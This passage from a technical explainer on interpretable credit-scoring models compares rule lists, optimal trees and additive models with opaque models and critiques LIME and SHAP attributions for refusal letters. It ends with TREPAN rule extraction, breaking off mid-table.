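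Searching for the best rule list is difficult because there are so many candidates, but CORELS can eliminate whole groups of them at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.290 and $\lambda$ is 0.005. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 28.5 per cent of borrowers, later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because the first rule that matches a borrower decides the classification. Every list that begins with those two rules scores at least 0.285 + 2(0.005) = 0.295, so the program can discard them all. CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a modest number of columns, since the number of possible rules multiplies with each column.

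Tree methods such as GOSDT and STreeD instead rely on the fact that, once a tree has split borrowers into two groups, the best subtree for one group does not depend on the other. They can therefore solve each group separately and store the answer for reuse. SPLIT, a faster method from 2025, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses splits greedily near the leaves. GOSDT can also take its candidate thresholds from boosted trees, another case of using an opaque model to build a readable one.

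An additive model gives each input its own points or curve and sums the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the best-known modern version, Microsoft's explainable boosting machine (EBM), whose prediction is a sum of contributions that a user can plot one input at a time. This is useful to American lenders because both methods that Regulation B's commentary suggests for choosing refusal reasons need separate points for each factor. However, a plain sum cannot express a combination, for example that heavy debt matters more for someone new to a job. Some additive models include selected pairs of inputs to allow for this, which makes them harder to read.

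Other programs list the whole Rashomon set (all the models with near-best accuracy) for small trees or additive models instead of returning a single model. A credit officer can then reject a tree that penalises people for staying longer in a job and choose another from the set.

### The FICO challenge of 2018

A 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, provided data for an early public test of whether an opaque model is needed. Entrants had to build an opaque model of default and then explain it. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe the data as 9,871 applications from homeowners for credit secured on their homes, with 23 columns. The outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Averaged across several ways of preparing the data, accuracy ranged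 from 70.7 per cent for the weakest method to 72.6 per cent for both boosting and plain logistic regression.

Rudin's team ignored part of the instructions and entered a readable model built from additive pieces, which won a special prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared it with other methods on ten test portions of the data:

| Model | Accuracy | Readable |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | yes |
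| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | yes, with few inputs |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | no |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | no |

A single tree with seven leaves, which took eight seconds to fit, also reached about 72 per cent. The opaque models had no visible advantage, but the spreads are larger than the differences, so the table does not show that the additive model is better. A dataset of this size also could not reliably reveal an advantage of half a point, which might be worth a lot to a large bank. One of the columns, ExternalRiskEstimate, appears from its name to be a risk score calculated elsewhere. If so, part of the difficult work may have been done before these models were fitted, and a readable model that uses the column depends on a score whose calculation the reader cannot inspect.

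The models also relied on different variables to reach similar accuracy. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the values of ExternalRiskEstimate, the error measure rose by 18 per cent for the boosted trees but only 2 per cent for logistic regression. Logistic regression depended much more on the share of available credit that borrowers were using. A refused applicant could therefore receive different reasons from two equally accurate models, with each reason true of the model it came from.

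### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Opaque models have improved a great deal since then, mainly through *tabular foundation models*. The best known, TabPFN, is a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a table of past cases with their outcomes, it predicts the outcome of a new case without further training.

TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, compares methods head to head and rates them by Elo, the chess system, in which a higher rating means more wins. In the first version, described in *TabArena* (2025), a tuned ensemble of boosted trees from the LightGBM package rated 1,532 and TabPFN's second version rated 1,414. By September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported ratings of 1,866 for the new TabPFN and 1,404 for the LightGBM ensemble, a lead of 462 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 93 per cent of the time. Ratings from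 different leaderboards are not comparable, but the order of the two methods has reversed.

Readable models do poorly in the newest large comparison. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 41 methods on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark. On its 98 classification datasets, the leading foundation model has a rating of 1,405, the LightGBM ensemble 1,143 and the best linear model 949. This is evidence against the general claim that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. But the linear models are the only readable ones in the comparison, which has no optimal trees, rule lists or EBMs. The best linear model also comes close to the tuned ensemble of random forests, a classic opaque method, which has a rating of 962.

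An Elo rating counts wins, and a method can win nearly every time by a tiny margin. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3 beats XGBoost's boosted trees 0.842 to 0.828 on a small diabetes dataset, but loses 0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792 on two large intensive-care datasets. Prior Labs also reports that tuned conventional neural networks still lead on very large tables and on tables where the test cases come later than the training cases. Both conditions are relevant to lenders, whose data are often large and always ordered in time.

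The closest recent match to a lender's gap test comes from medicine. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested whether an EBM fell short of its rivals by more than 0.005, a margin fixed in advance. It did not: the EBM reached 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for the CatBoost package's boosted trees and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. Scoring 88,413 people took the EBM a tenth of a second and TabICL over 19 minutes. *Leakage*, the problem named in the title, can also distort a lender's test. It occurs when an input gives away the outcome. A lender's table might include calls from the collections department, which begin only after a borrower falls behind. A flexible model may exploit such a column better than a simple one and appear to justify its complexity.

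Foundation models are also hard to explain. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found recognisable structure inside TabPFN but says that researchers still understand little about how such models compute their predictions. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last stage of such a model so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes. The modified model matched existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A lender using it could show which past borrowers counted most towards Ben's score, but not what made them similar to him, because the earlier stages remain opaque.

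### What a gap is worth

None of these benchmarks can tell a particular lender how large its own gap is. Suppose the lender keeps back 10,000 recent loans with known outcomes and tries a rule list and a boosted model on them. The list is right about 71.0 per cent of them and the boosted model about 71.8 per cent. They make the same decision on 9,400 loans, so the whole difference comes from the other 600:

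| Boosted model | Rule list | Repaid | Did not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | refuse | 300 | 25 |
| refuse | approve | 235 | 40 |

The boosted model is right in 340 of these cases (300 + 40) and the list in 260, which gives the gap of 80 loans, or 0.8 points.

To see how much of the gap could be luck, the analyst uses *paired resampling*. She draws 10,000 loans at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping both models' decisions on each loan together, then calculates the gap. She does this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results run from about 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the boosted model is probably more accurate. If she had treated the two accuracy figures as coming from separate groups of borrowers, the range would have been about −0.5 to 2.1, and luck could have explained the gap. Pairing narrows the range because the 9,400 loans on which the models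 agree add nothing to the gap.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a default costs the lender more than refusing a good loan. Suppose a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $5,000, so one default wipes out the profit on eight good loans. The boosted model's extra approvals earn $180,000 and lose $125,000. Its extra refusals avoid $200,000 of losses and give up $141,000 of profit. Altogether, the model is worth $114,000 more than the list per 10,000 applicants, and resampling in dollars gives a range of about $30,000 to $198,000. The range is wide relative to the estimate because most of the uncertainty comes from 65 defaults. With only 1,000 test loans, it would run from a loss of about $150,000 to a gain of $378,000, too wide to show whether the model or the list is worth more.

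Now assume that validating and monitoring the boosted model, and producing reliable refusal reasons from it, costs $150,000 a year more than for the list. The answer then depends on the size of the business:

| Applications a year | Extra value of the boosted model | Compared with $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $15,000 to $99,000 | below |
| 10,000 | $30,000 to $198,000 | unclear |
| 100,000 | $300,000 to $1,980,000 | above |

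Resampling measures only how much a result varies with the sample drawn. It cannot account for a recession, or for applicants who were rejected under the old policy and whose repayment nobody observed.

### Choosing what to build

The test leads to a procedure that a lender can write down before it sees any results.

1. Set the limit first. Decide how much value a readable model may give up each year, based on the extra cost of running an opaque one. Remove leaking columns and keep back the most recent loans for the final test.
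2. Fit the strongest opaque model available, then try to match it with an additive model, an optimal tree and a rule list. Rudin and colleagues recommend this order, because without a strong baseline nobody knows what the readable models are missing. Use separate data to choose among the candidates.
3. If the whole range for the gap lies below the limit, use the directly trained readable model. Extraction would add a step and risk copying the opaque model's errors.
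4. If the range includes the limit, collect more test loans or improve the columns. If neither is possible, the readable model is the safer choice, because staff can see its faults and its reasons for refusal are true.
5. If the whole range lies above the limit, try extraction. The ten income rules show that an opaque model can lead to good rules that a direct search misses. Judge the extracted rules on real outcomes, by the same paired test. Extraction is also the natural choice when a firm can query a model but has too few outcomes to train its own, though Rudin and colleagues warn that imitating a fixed model usually does involve a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.
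6. If the extracted rules also fall short, keep the opaque model, or let rules decide the clear cases and the model decide the rest. Either way, the lender must still be able to give refused applicants the true reasons.

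## Explaining an opaque model with feature attributions, and where this fails

A lender that keeps its opaque model still owes Ben a true reason for refusing him. Feature attribution is a common way to look for one. It divides Ben's score among his inputs, and the lender lists the inputs with the largest shares in its letter. LIME and SHAP can produce attributions for any model the lender can query. These attributions are often useful to analysts, but they can identify the wrong reason even when the software works correctly.

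### How LIME and SHAP calculate their scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case. For Ben it works like this:

1. The program makes several thousand variants of Ben's application by changing his inputs at random.
2. It runs the model $f$ on each variant and records the score.
3. It gives each variant $z$ a weight $w(z)$, which is larger the more the variant resembles Ben.
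4. It finds the linear formula $g$ with the smallest weighted error, $\sum_z w(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2$.
5. It reports the coefficients of $g$.

Suppose the formula adds 6 points for each missed payment and a sixth of a point for each percentage point of income spent on debt. To calculate how much each feature contributes, the analyst multiplies its slope (the points added per unit) by Ben's distance from the average applicant on that feature. If the average applicant has missed 0.2 payments and spends 33 per cent of income on debt, Ben's missed payment contributes 4.8 points (6 × 0.8) and his debt contributes 2 points (12 ÷ 6).

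The weights should keep the formula local, but Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) point out in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that LIME draws its variants from the whole range of the data and that its default neighbourhood is too wide to count as local. With this default, on a diabetes dataset, LIME's formula had a typical error of 25 percentage points in reproducing a random forest's probabilities. Their own method draws variants only from a ball around the case and fits a nonlinear formula, which cut the error to 6 points. Across all their tests, its error averaged 65 per cent less than LIME's.

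SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are Ben's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between his score and the average score of a background group of applicants. Starting from that average, the calculation sets one input after another to Ben's value and credits each with the change that follows. The change depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders. If $N$ is the set of inputs and $v(S)$ is the average score when the inputs in $S$ have Ben's values and the rest vary, the share of input $i$ is

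$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

If the average score is 8 per cent, Ben's shares must add up to 6 points, perhaps 4.5 for the missed payment, 2.5 for debt and −1 for his six years in the job. This property, called *completeness*, is a large part of SHAP's appeal, because the shares account for the whole difference between Ben's score and the average. Exact shares can be slow to compute because the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of columns. The 23 columns of the FICO data have 8.4 million subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample, though it has a faster version for tree-based models.

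### Two models with the same scores

Suppose an applicant has two bad marks, A and B, and the baseline applicant used for comparison has neither. One model declines anyone with A *or* B. Another declines only people with A *and* B. Both decline this applicant. Writing 1 for "decline" and 0 for "approve", the share of mark A is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(A,B)-v(B)].$$

For the "or" model this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. For the "and" model it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. Mark B gets the same share by symmetry.

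| Model | Score for A | Score for B | Decision after removing one mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines on "A or B" | ½ | ½ | decline |
| Declines on "A and B" | ½ | ½ | approve |

An applicant who clears one threshold gets the loan from the "and" model but is still refused by the "or" model. The attributions are identical, so a reader can't tell from them which model is in use.

A different baseline changes the numbers. If the comparison group contains all four combinations of marks in equal numbers, each mark scores ⅛ under "or" and ⅜ under "and". If one applicant in ten has A and, independently, one in ten has B, each mark scores 0.41 under "or" and 0.50 under "and". An analyst who knew the exact baseline could distinguish the two models from their scores. But a refusal letter lists reasons without numbers, and it would list A and B as equal reasons in all of these cases. The CJEU suggested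 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a customer might learn how far different data would have changed the result, and these scores do not contain that information.

### What no reading of the scores can guarantee

The example used yes-or-no inputs, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader result about continuous inputs. The result covers every method that is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

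A model that scores applicants on debt alone illustrates the proof idea. It gives Ben 14 per cent and averages 8 per cent over all applicants, so debt gets an attribution of +6. A second model gives Ben the same score and has the same average, so debt again gets +6, but the score it gives falls slightly as debt rises past Ben's level. Paying off a little debt helps Ben under one model and hurts him under the other. Someone can always build such a pair, because changing how a model treats applicants far from Ben changes the average without affecting the scores of applicants with debt close to his.

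Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of tests. An analyst wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near Ben, for instance whether his score rises or falls with debt, and decides by looking only at the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of deciding correctly in each of the two cases, taken over the least favourable model. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

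A coin toss achieves 50 per cent on both. No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem requires a family of models flexible enough that their predictions can vary freely for inputs far from Ben's, which is true of neural networks but not linear models. It is also a worst-case result, and a trained credit model may be much better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages, and found that for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's slope between a quarter and half of the time.

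They then trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. LIME and plain gradients did better on some of the tabular data. The direction test is slightly unfair to SHAP because it treats a positive score as a sign that the output rises with the input. In a linear model of credit risk, an applicant with below-average debt gets a negative score for debt even though more debt would raise the risk. An analyst who allowed for this would do better in practice, but the theorem holds however the scores are interpreted.

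They recommend querying the model directly instead. To learn whether debt matters for inputs close to Ben's, the analyst changes his debt and reruns the model. Their formula shows that this can take few queries. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the analyst wants to detect a change of 1 per cent in the output when the input moves by up to 5 per cent. Five random queries detect it with a probability of 92 per cent. Moving ten inputs together takes about 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A scoring model can usually process that many in seconds or minutes.

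### Credit for inputs that do not matter

Since 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang have criticized SHAP's foundations on other grounds. They call an input *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision. Any other input is irrelevant, because it is never needed to guarantee the decision. In the "or" model, either A or B alone guarantees a refusal, while in the "and" model only A and B together do.

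A tiny model shows the problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe one with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is "yes", the output is always 1. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". Take a case where both are "yes". The first input fixes the output at 1, and the second is irrelevant. Averaging over the four possible cases gives $v(\varnothing)=0.75$, $v(1)=1$, $v(2)=1.25$ and $v(1,2)=1$, so

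$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

The irrelevant input receives all the attribution, while the input that determined the output receives none. These Shapley values are exact, so more computing power would not help. Létoffé and colleagues also construct smooth, continuous models whose Shapley values have the same fault.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62 per cent of these functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases, and in 1.9 per cent an irrelevant input ranked first in at least one case. Counted case by case, the paper's totals give 10 per cent and 0.16 per cent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any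 number of inputs. These results don't give a failure rate for real credit models, which are not a random draw from all possible functions.

Averaged over all cases, a "yes" on the second input raises the output by half a point. SHAP includes this average effect, so its scores are correct for what they measure. But a refusal letter explains a single decision, and citing an input that made no difference to that decision leads the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

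Létoffé and colleagues propose a replacement, nuSHAP, which keeps Shapley's formula but sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the decision and to 0 otherwise. Irrelevant inputs then always score zero. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets and concluded that the two have essentially no correlation. That conclusion is too strong, since the average overlap among the top inputs was 0.84 on the small iris dataset (1 would be a perfect match), although it was below 0.1 on one larger table and zero on images of handwritten digits. nuSHAP also doesn't solve the earlier problem. It too gives A and B one half each under both "or" and "and", so its scores don't distinguish the two models, although the minimal sets do.

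### Disagreement between methods

Analysts often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

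The interviewees cared about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign, and much less about the numbers themselves. Krishna and colleagues built measures of these concerns and applied them to six explanation methods. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common, and *sign agreement* also requires those inputs to push the prediction in the same direction. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS re-arrest data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on a German credit dataset, which has 20 inputs instead of seven. It was also generally at least as bad for neural networks, which most need explaining, as for logistic regression.

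Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. With several methods and settings available, someone with a stake in the outcome can choose the explanation that suits them best.

Recent credit studies find partial agreement between feature attributions. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs for a credit-risk model, but LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked only eleventh for SHAP. A lender that gives up to four reasons would therefore send different letters depending on which method it used. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, for card defaults in Taiwan, the strongest and weakest predictors kept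 stable SHAP ranks from one model to another, while the ranks of other predictors varied a lot. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the models, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, as they did on the FICO data.

*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement among two versions of SHAP, LIME and a set of rules as support for a pattern, and disagreement as a warning. The warning is sound, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because different methods can miss the same thing. LIME and SHAP, for example, would both score A and B equally whether the model's rule is "A or B" or "A and B", so their agreement would not show which rule the model uses.

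### Decisions that combine models with rules

Few business decisions come straight from a model. Even the simple lender applies a rule to its model's output, refusing anyone above 10 per cent, and many firms combine several models with several rules. Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and SHAP on such systems in *SMACE*. One of their examples has three inputs between 0 and 1 and a single rule, which accepts an applicant only if the first input is at most 0.5, the second at least 0.6 and the third at least 0.2.

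An applicant with values 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 fails the first condition narrowly and the second by a wide margin. SHAP gave both failures the same score, −0.08, and LIME gave both −0.21. A rule's output changes only at its threshold, so a small change to this applicant's inputs has no effect on the output, and the scores don't show how far away each threshold is. In another case, the third input sat exactly on its threshold and passed, yet LIME gave it −0.20, almost as low as the −0.22 for the one input that failed.

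Their own method, SMACE, reads the rules directly and uses SHAP only for the models inside the system. It gives an input more weight the closer it is to its threshold, so the narrow failure gets −0.9 and the wide one −0.5. This reflects one definition of importance, and an applicant might reasonably consider the wide failure the bigger obstacle. Either way, the distances are more useful than two equal scores.

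Results on realistic data were mixed. Lopardo and colleagues took 100 rejected cases from each of three systems, changed the inputs that each method had marked as harmful, and counted how often the decision improved. SMACE did best on a cancer-treatment system and tied with SHAP on fraud detection, while on retention offers for phone customers the differences were within the margin of error. So LIME and SHAP are worse at ranking the inputs that count against someone than at finding them. Where the rules are known, a lender has no reason to estimate their effect, because it can look up which condition failed. When a rule refuses someone outright, Regulation B's commentary requires the lender to disclose that condition.

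### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

These results show that attributions can fail, but not how much of a typical model they convey. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measure this directly in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, an analyst should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it.

Besides LIME and SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer tested two methods that draw one curve per input for the whole model. For each value of an input, a *partial dependence plot* (PDP) shows the model's average output when every case in the data is given that value and its other inputs stay the same. If the inputs are related, some of the resulting cases are impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) avoids most of these cases by changing the input only within a narrow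 interval around each case's real value and adding up the resulting changes in output. SHAP and LIME score single cases, so the researchers produced curves from them by sorting the cases into 20 groups by the value of each input and averaging the scores in each group.

They then read the value from each curve for a new case and added these values to the average output. For Ben, this might mean starting at the average of 8 per cent, adding 4.2 for the missed payment and 2.3 for debt, and subtracting 1 for his job, which gives 13.5 per cent against the model's 14. This step takes only the overall level from the model, so a good match must come from the explanation. The tests covered 13 real datasets, four model families (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) and 20 random splits of each dataset. The table gives the average R² against the model's output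 on new cases.

| Method | As produced | With curve values shuffled | With a fitted weight for each curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling rearranges the values along each curve, so heavy debt might be assigned the effect of light debt. The scores then fall below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. This confirms that the test responds to the explanation's content. SHAP's lead over the other methods is statistically reliable, but ALE and PDP score too closely to rank. LIME improves most with fitted weights because its curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat.

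The ranking depends on whether the inputs are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent of one another, the sum of the PDP curves is the best summary of a model among those that add up one function per input. On five artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP. SHAP's advantage appears only when inputs are related, as they nearly always are in lending. The real-data average slightly favors PDP, because they dropped one dataset on which PDP failed badly enough to dominate the results.

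A control experiment makes the scores look less impressive. Selbæk and Hammer drew curves without any explanation method, by averaging the model's own outputs within each group. With fitted weights, these curves reached an R² of 0.781. SHAP scored only about 0.04 higher, and LIME scored lower, at 0.762.

The curves leave out the *interaction*, the way that the effect of one mark depends on the other. In the models with marks A and B, if all four combinations are equally common, the best sum of one curve per mark has an R² of 0.67 for both the "or" model and the "and" model, and the curves are identical. The interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance, and an applicant needs to know it to decide whether to clear one mark.

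Selbæk and Hammer also compared predictions with real outcomes using AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The opaque models averaged 0.917 across datasets and model families, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. They interpret this as some evidence against Rudin's view, arguing that a firm can keep the opaque model's accuracy and lose little of what an additive model would have shown.

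But the same figures support Rudin at least as well. The additive model predicts slightly better than the one rebuilt from SHAP, and its curves show exactly how it computes its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' extra 0.017 to interactions, which no additive explanation can convey. So if a lender keeps an opaque model for its extra accuracy, the explanations omit the interactions that produce it. The lender can use the gap test on its own loans to judge whether 0.017 is worth having.

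### Quality scores that reward damage

Vendors and researchers often support an explanation with a quality score. Selbæk and Hammer tested six such scores, including their own, by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether the intact version scored better. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it did, where guessing would give 50%.

| Quality score | What it measures | Against heavy noise | Against shuffled curves |
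|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | whether replacing groups of inputs changes the output as their scores predict | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Rebuilding the model | R² against the model's output | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Max-sensitivity | how little the explanation changes when the case changes slightly | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Infidelity | whether small random changes have the predicted effect | 96.2 | 34.7 |
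| Sparseness | how far the credit falls on a few inputs | 36.4 | 29.1 |
| Complexity | how far the credit is spread out (less is better) | 33.8 | 28.3 |

Damaged explanations usually scored better than undamaged ones on sparseness and complexity. Random noise tends to inflate the values given to a few inputs, which makes the explanation look tidier. Infidelity works for noise but not for shuffling, because it depends mainly on the size of the values, which shuffling doesn't change. The experiment damaged curves rather than the original attributions, which may favour some metrics over others. Still, if a shuffled explanation scores better than the real one on a metric, that metric cannot be evidence that the explanation is faithful, and a high sparseness score shows an auditor only that the explanation is short.

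### What attributions are good for

SHAP's popularity does not establish its rigour, as Létoffé and colleagues point out in reply to a common defence of the method. The defence is that SHAP has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals and that its founding paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. Two other defences are stronger.

Attributions help with debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as signals to use alongside other checks, and takes no position on their value as explanations. Suppose SHAP gives a large score to the column that records calls from the collections department. An analyst looks at the column, recognises the leakage and removes it. If the lead had been false, the analyst would have lost an hour. A false reason in a refusal letter harms the applicant much more, and nobody at the lender may ever notice. A high score is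 a good reason to investigate a column, but Bilodeau and colleagues' results mean that a score near zero is not a good reason to rule it out. They cite a study of clinical trials that relied on such scores, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival.

Attributions also summarise nearly additive models well. If a model just adds up one function per input, it has no interactions for the summary to omit, and SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly, apart from sampling error. But nearly additive models are also the easiest to replace with readable ones, so this defence of attributions matters most to firms that cannot replace the model, for instance because a vendor owns it.

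### Tests to run before relying on an attribution

A lender can check its own explanations with a few days' work and access to the model.

1. Start with toy models whose logic is known, using the same software and settings as in production. Include the "or" and "and" models, a model that ignores one column, and a model whose score only ever rises with a certain input. Selbæk and Hammer now use a test of this kind to guard against a serious error that they found while developing their code: in regression mode, the standard LIME library stores its coefficients in two places with opposite signs, and the obvious place to look has the wrong ones.
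2. Take several hundred recent refusals, change the inputs named in each letter to acceptable values, and rerun the model. Do this for each input alone and then for all of them together, since in the "or" model no single change is enough. For Ben, removing the missed payment might bring his score down to 8 per cent, while cutting his debt to 39 per cent of income leaves it at 13. A letter that gave debt as his main reason would fail. The same test works for reasons taken from a rule surrogate or written by a language model, which can be wrong in their own ways.
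3. Repeat each explanation with a new random seed, a different background group and, for LIME, a narrower neighbourhood. Count how often the leading reason changes. If it changes with the seed, the software needs more samples. If it changes with the background group, the lender has to choose a group, write down why, and keep to it.
4. Compare two unrelated methods on the top four inputs and their signs. Send cases where they conflict to a person or settle them by rerunning the model, and do not count agreement as proof.
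5. Rebuild the model's scores from the explanation and calculate R² on new applicants, then again on those near the cut-off, where a small error can change the decision. Fitting a weight to each curve is a useful extra. In Selbæk and Hammer's artificial data it barely helped when inputs were independent, but raised the R² for a neural network by 59 per cent when they were strongly correlated. A large gain is a sign that related inputs are distorting the curves.
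6. Where rules and models work together, report failed conditions from the rules themselves, and use attribution only for what remains.

The second test matters most for refusal letters because it checks the explanation against the model's own behaviour. If many letters fail it, the lender can base its reasons on the reruns instead of the attributions, since the reruns at least identify changes that would have altered the decision.

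## Extracting rules from a trained model

A lender may decide to extract rules because the opaque model performed better in the gap test, or because a vendor owns the model and the lender has too few loan outcomes to train its own. Extraction has one advantage over learning from loan records, which is that the lender can get the model's decision on as many applications as it likes, including invented ones, but can find out whether someone repays only by lending and waiting.

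*Query-only* methods, also called pedagogical methods, submit cases to the model and record its answers, so they work even on a vendor's secret model. *Decompositional* methods also read the model's internal parts. The simplest query-only method replaces each outcome in the loan records with the model's decision, then fits an ordinary decision tree to the records. This method is weakest at the tree's lowest splits, which are based on very few cases because every split divides the data.

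### TREPAN: generating cases where data are thin

In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, proposed generating more cases wherever the tree runs short of them. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works like this:

1. Label every training case with the model's answer and ignore the true outcome.
2. Put all the cases in one node, then repeatedly pick a node to split. TREPAN picks the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is measured on those cases alone.
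3. If the node has fewer cases than a set minimum (1,000 in the experiments), generate more that satisfy every condition on the path to it, and label them with the model.
4. Choose the split that best separates the model's answers, then try to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an *m-of-n* test, such as "at least two of these three: a missed payment, debt over 40 per cent of income, under a year in the job".
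5. Stop splitting a node once nearly all its cases get the same answer, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit (15 splits in the experiments).

Suppose the lender has 2,000 past applications, and the model refuses 300 of them. The best first split is whether the applicant missed any payment. The model refuses 230 of the 320 applicants who did and 70 of the 1,680 who did not. If the tree predicts "refuse" for the first group and "approve" for the second, its prediction differs from the model's decision on 90 applications in the first group and 70 in the second. The two values in step 2 are 90/2,000 = 0.045 and 70/2,000 = 0.035, so TREPAN splits the smaller group next.

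That group has only 320 real applications, so TREPAN generates 680 more with at least one missed payment. With 1,000 labelled cases it finds a good split at 25 per cent of income spent on debt. The other group has enough real cases, and TREPAN splits it on time in the job. Counting only the real applications, the tree now looks like this:

| Applicant | Applications | Model refuses | Tree's answer | Disagreements |
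|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, debt over 25% | 240 | 222 | refuse | 18 |
| Missed a payment, debt 25% or less | 80 | 8 | approve | 8 |
| No missed payment, under 1 year in job | 60 | 52 | refuse | 8 |
| No missed payment, 1 year or more in job | 1,620 | 18 | approve | 18 |

The tree disagrees with the model on 52 of 2,000 applications, so its fidelity is 97.4 per cent. Unlike the three-rule list, it also gets Ben's second application right, because at 39 per cent he is still in the top row. But the model has no step at 25 per cent either, so advice to get down to 24 per cent could still mislead him.

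Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets against C4.5, a standard tree algorithm that learned directly from the true outcomes:

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Splits, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
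| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
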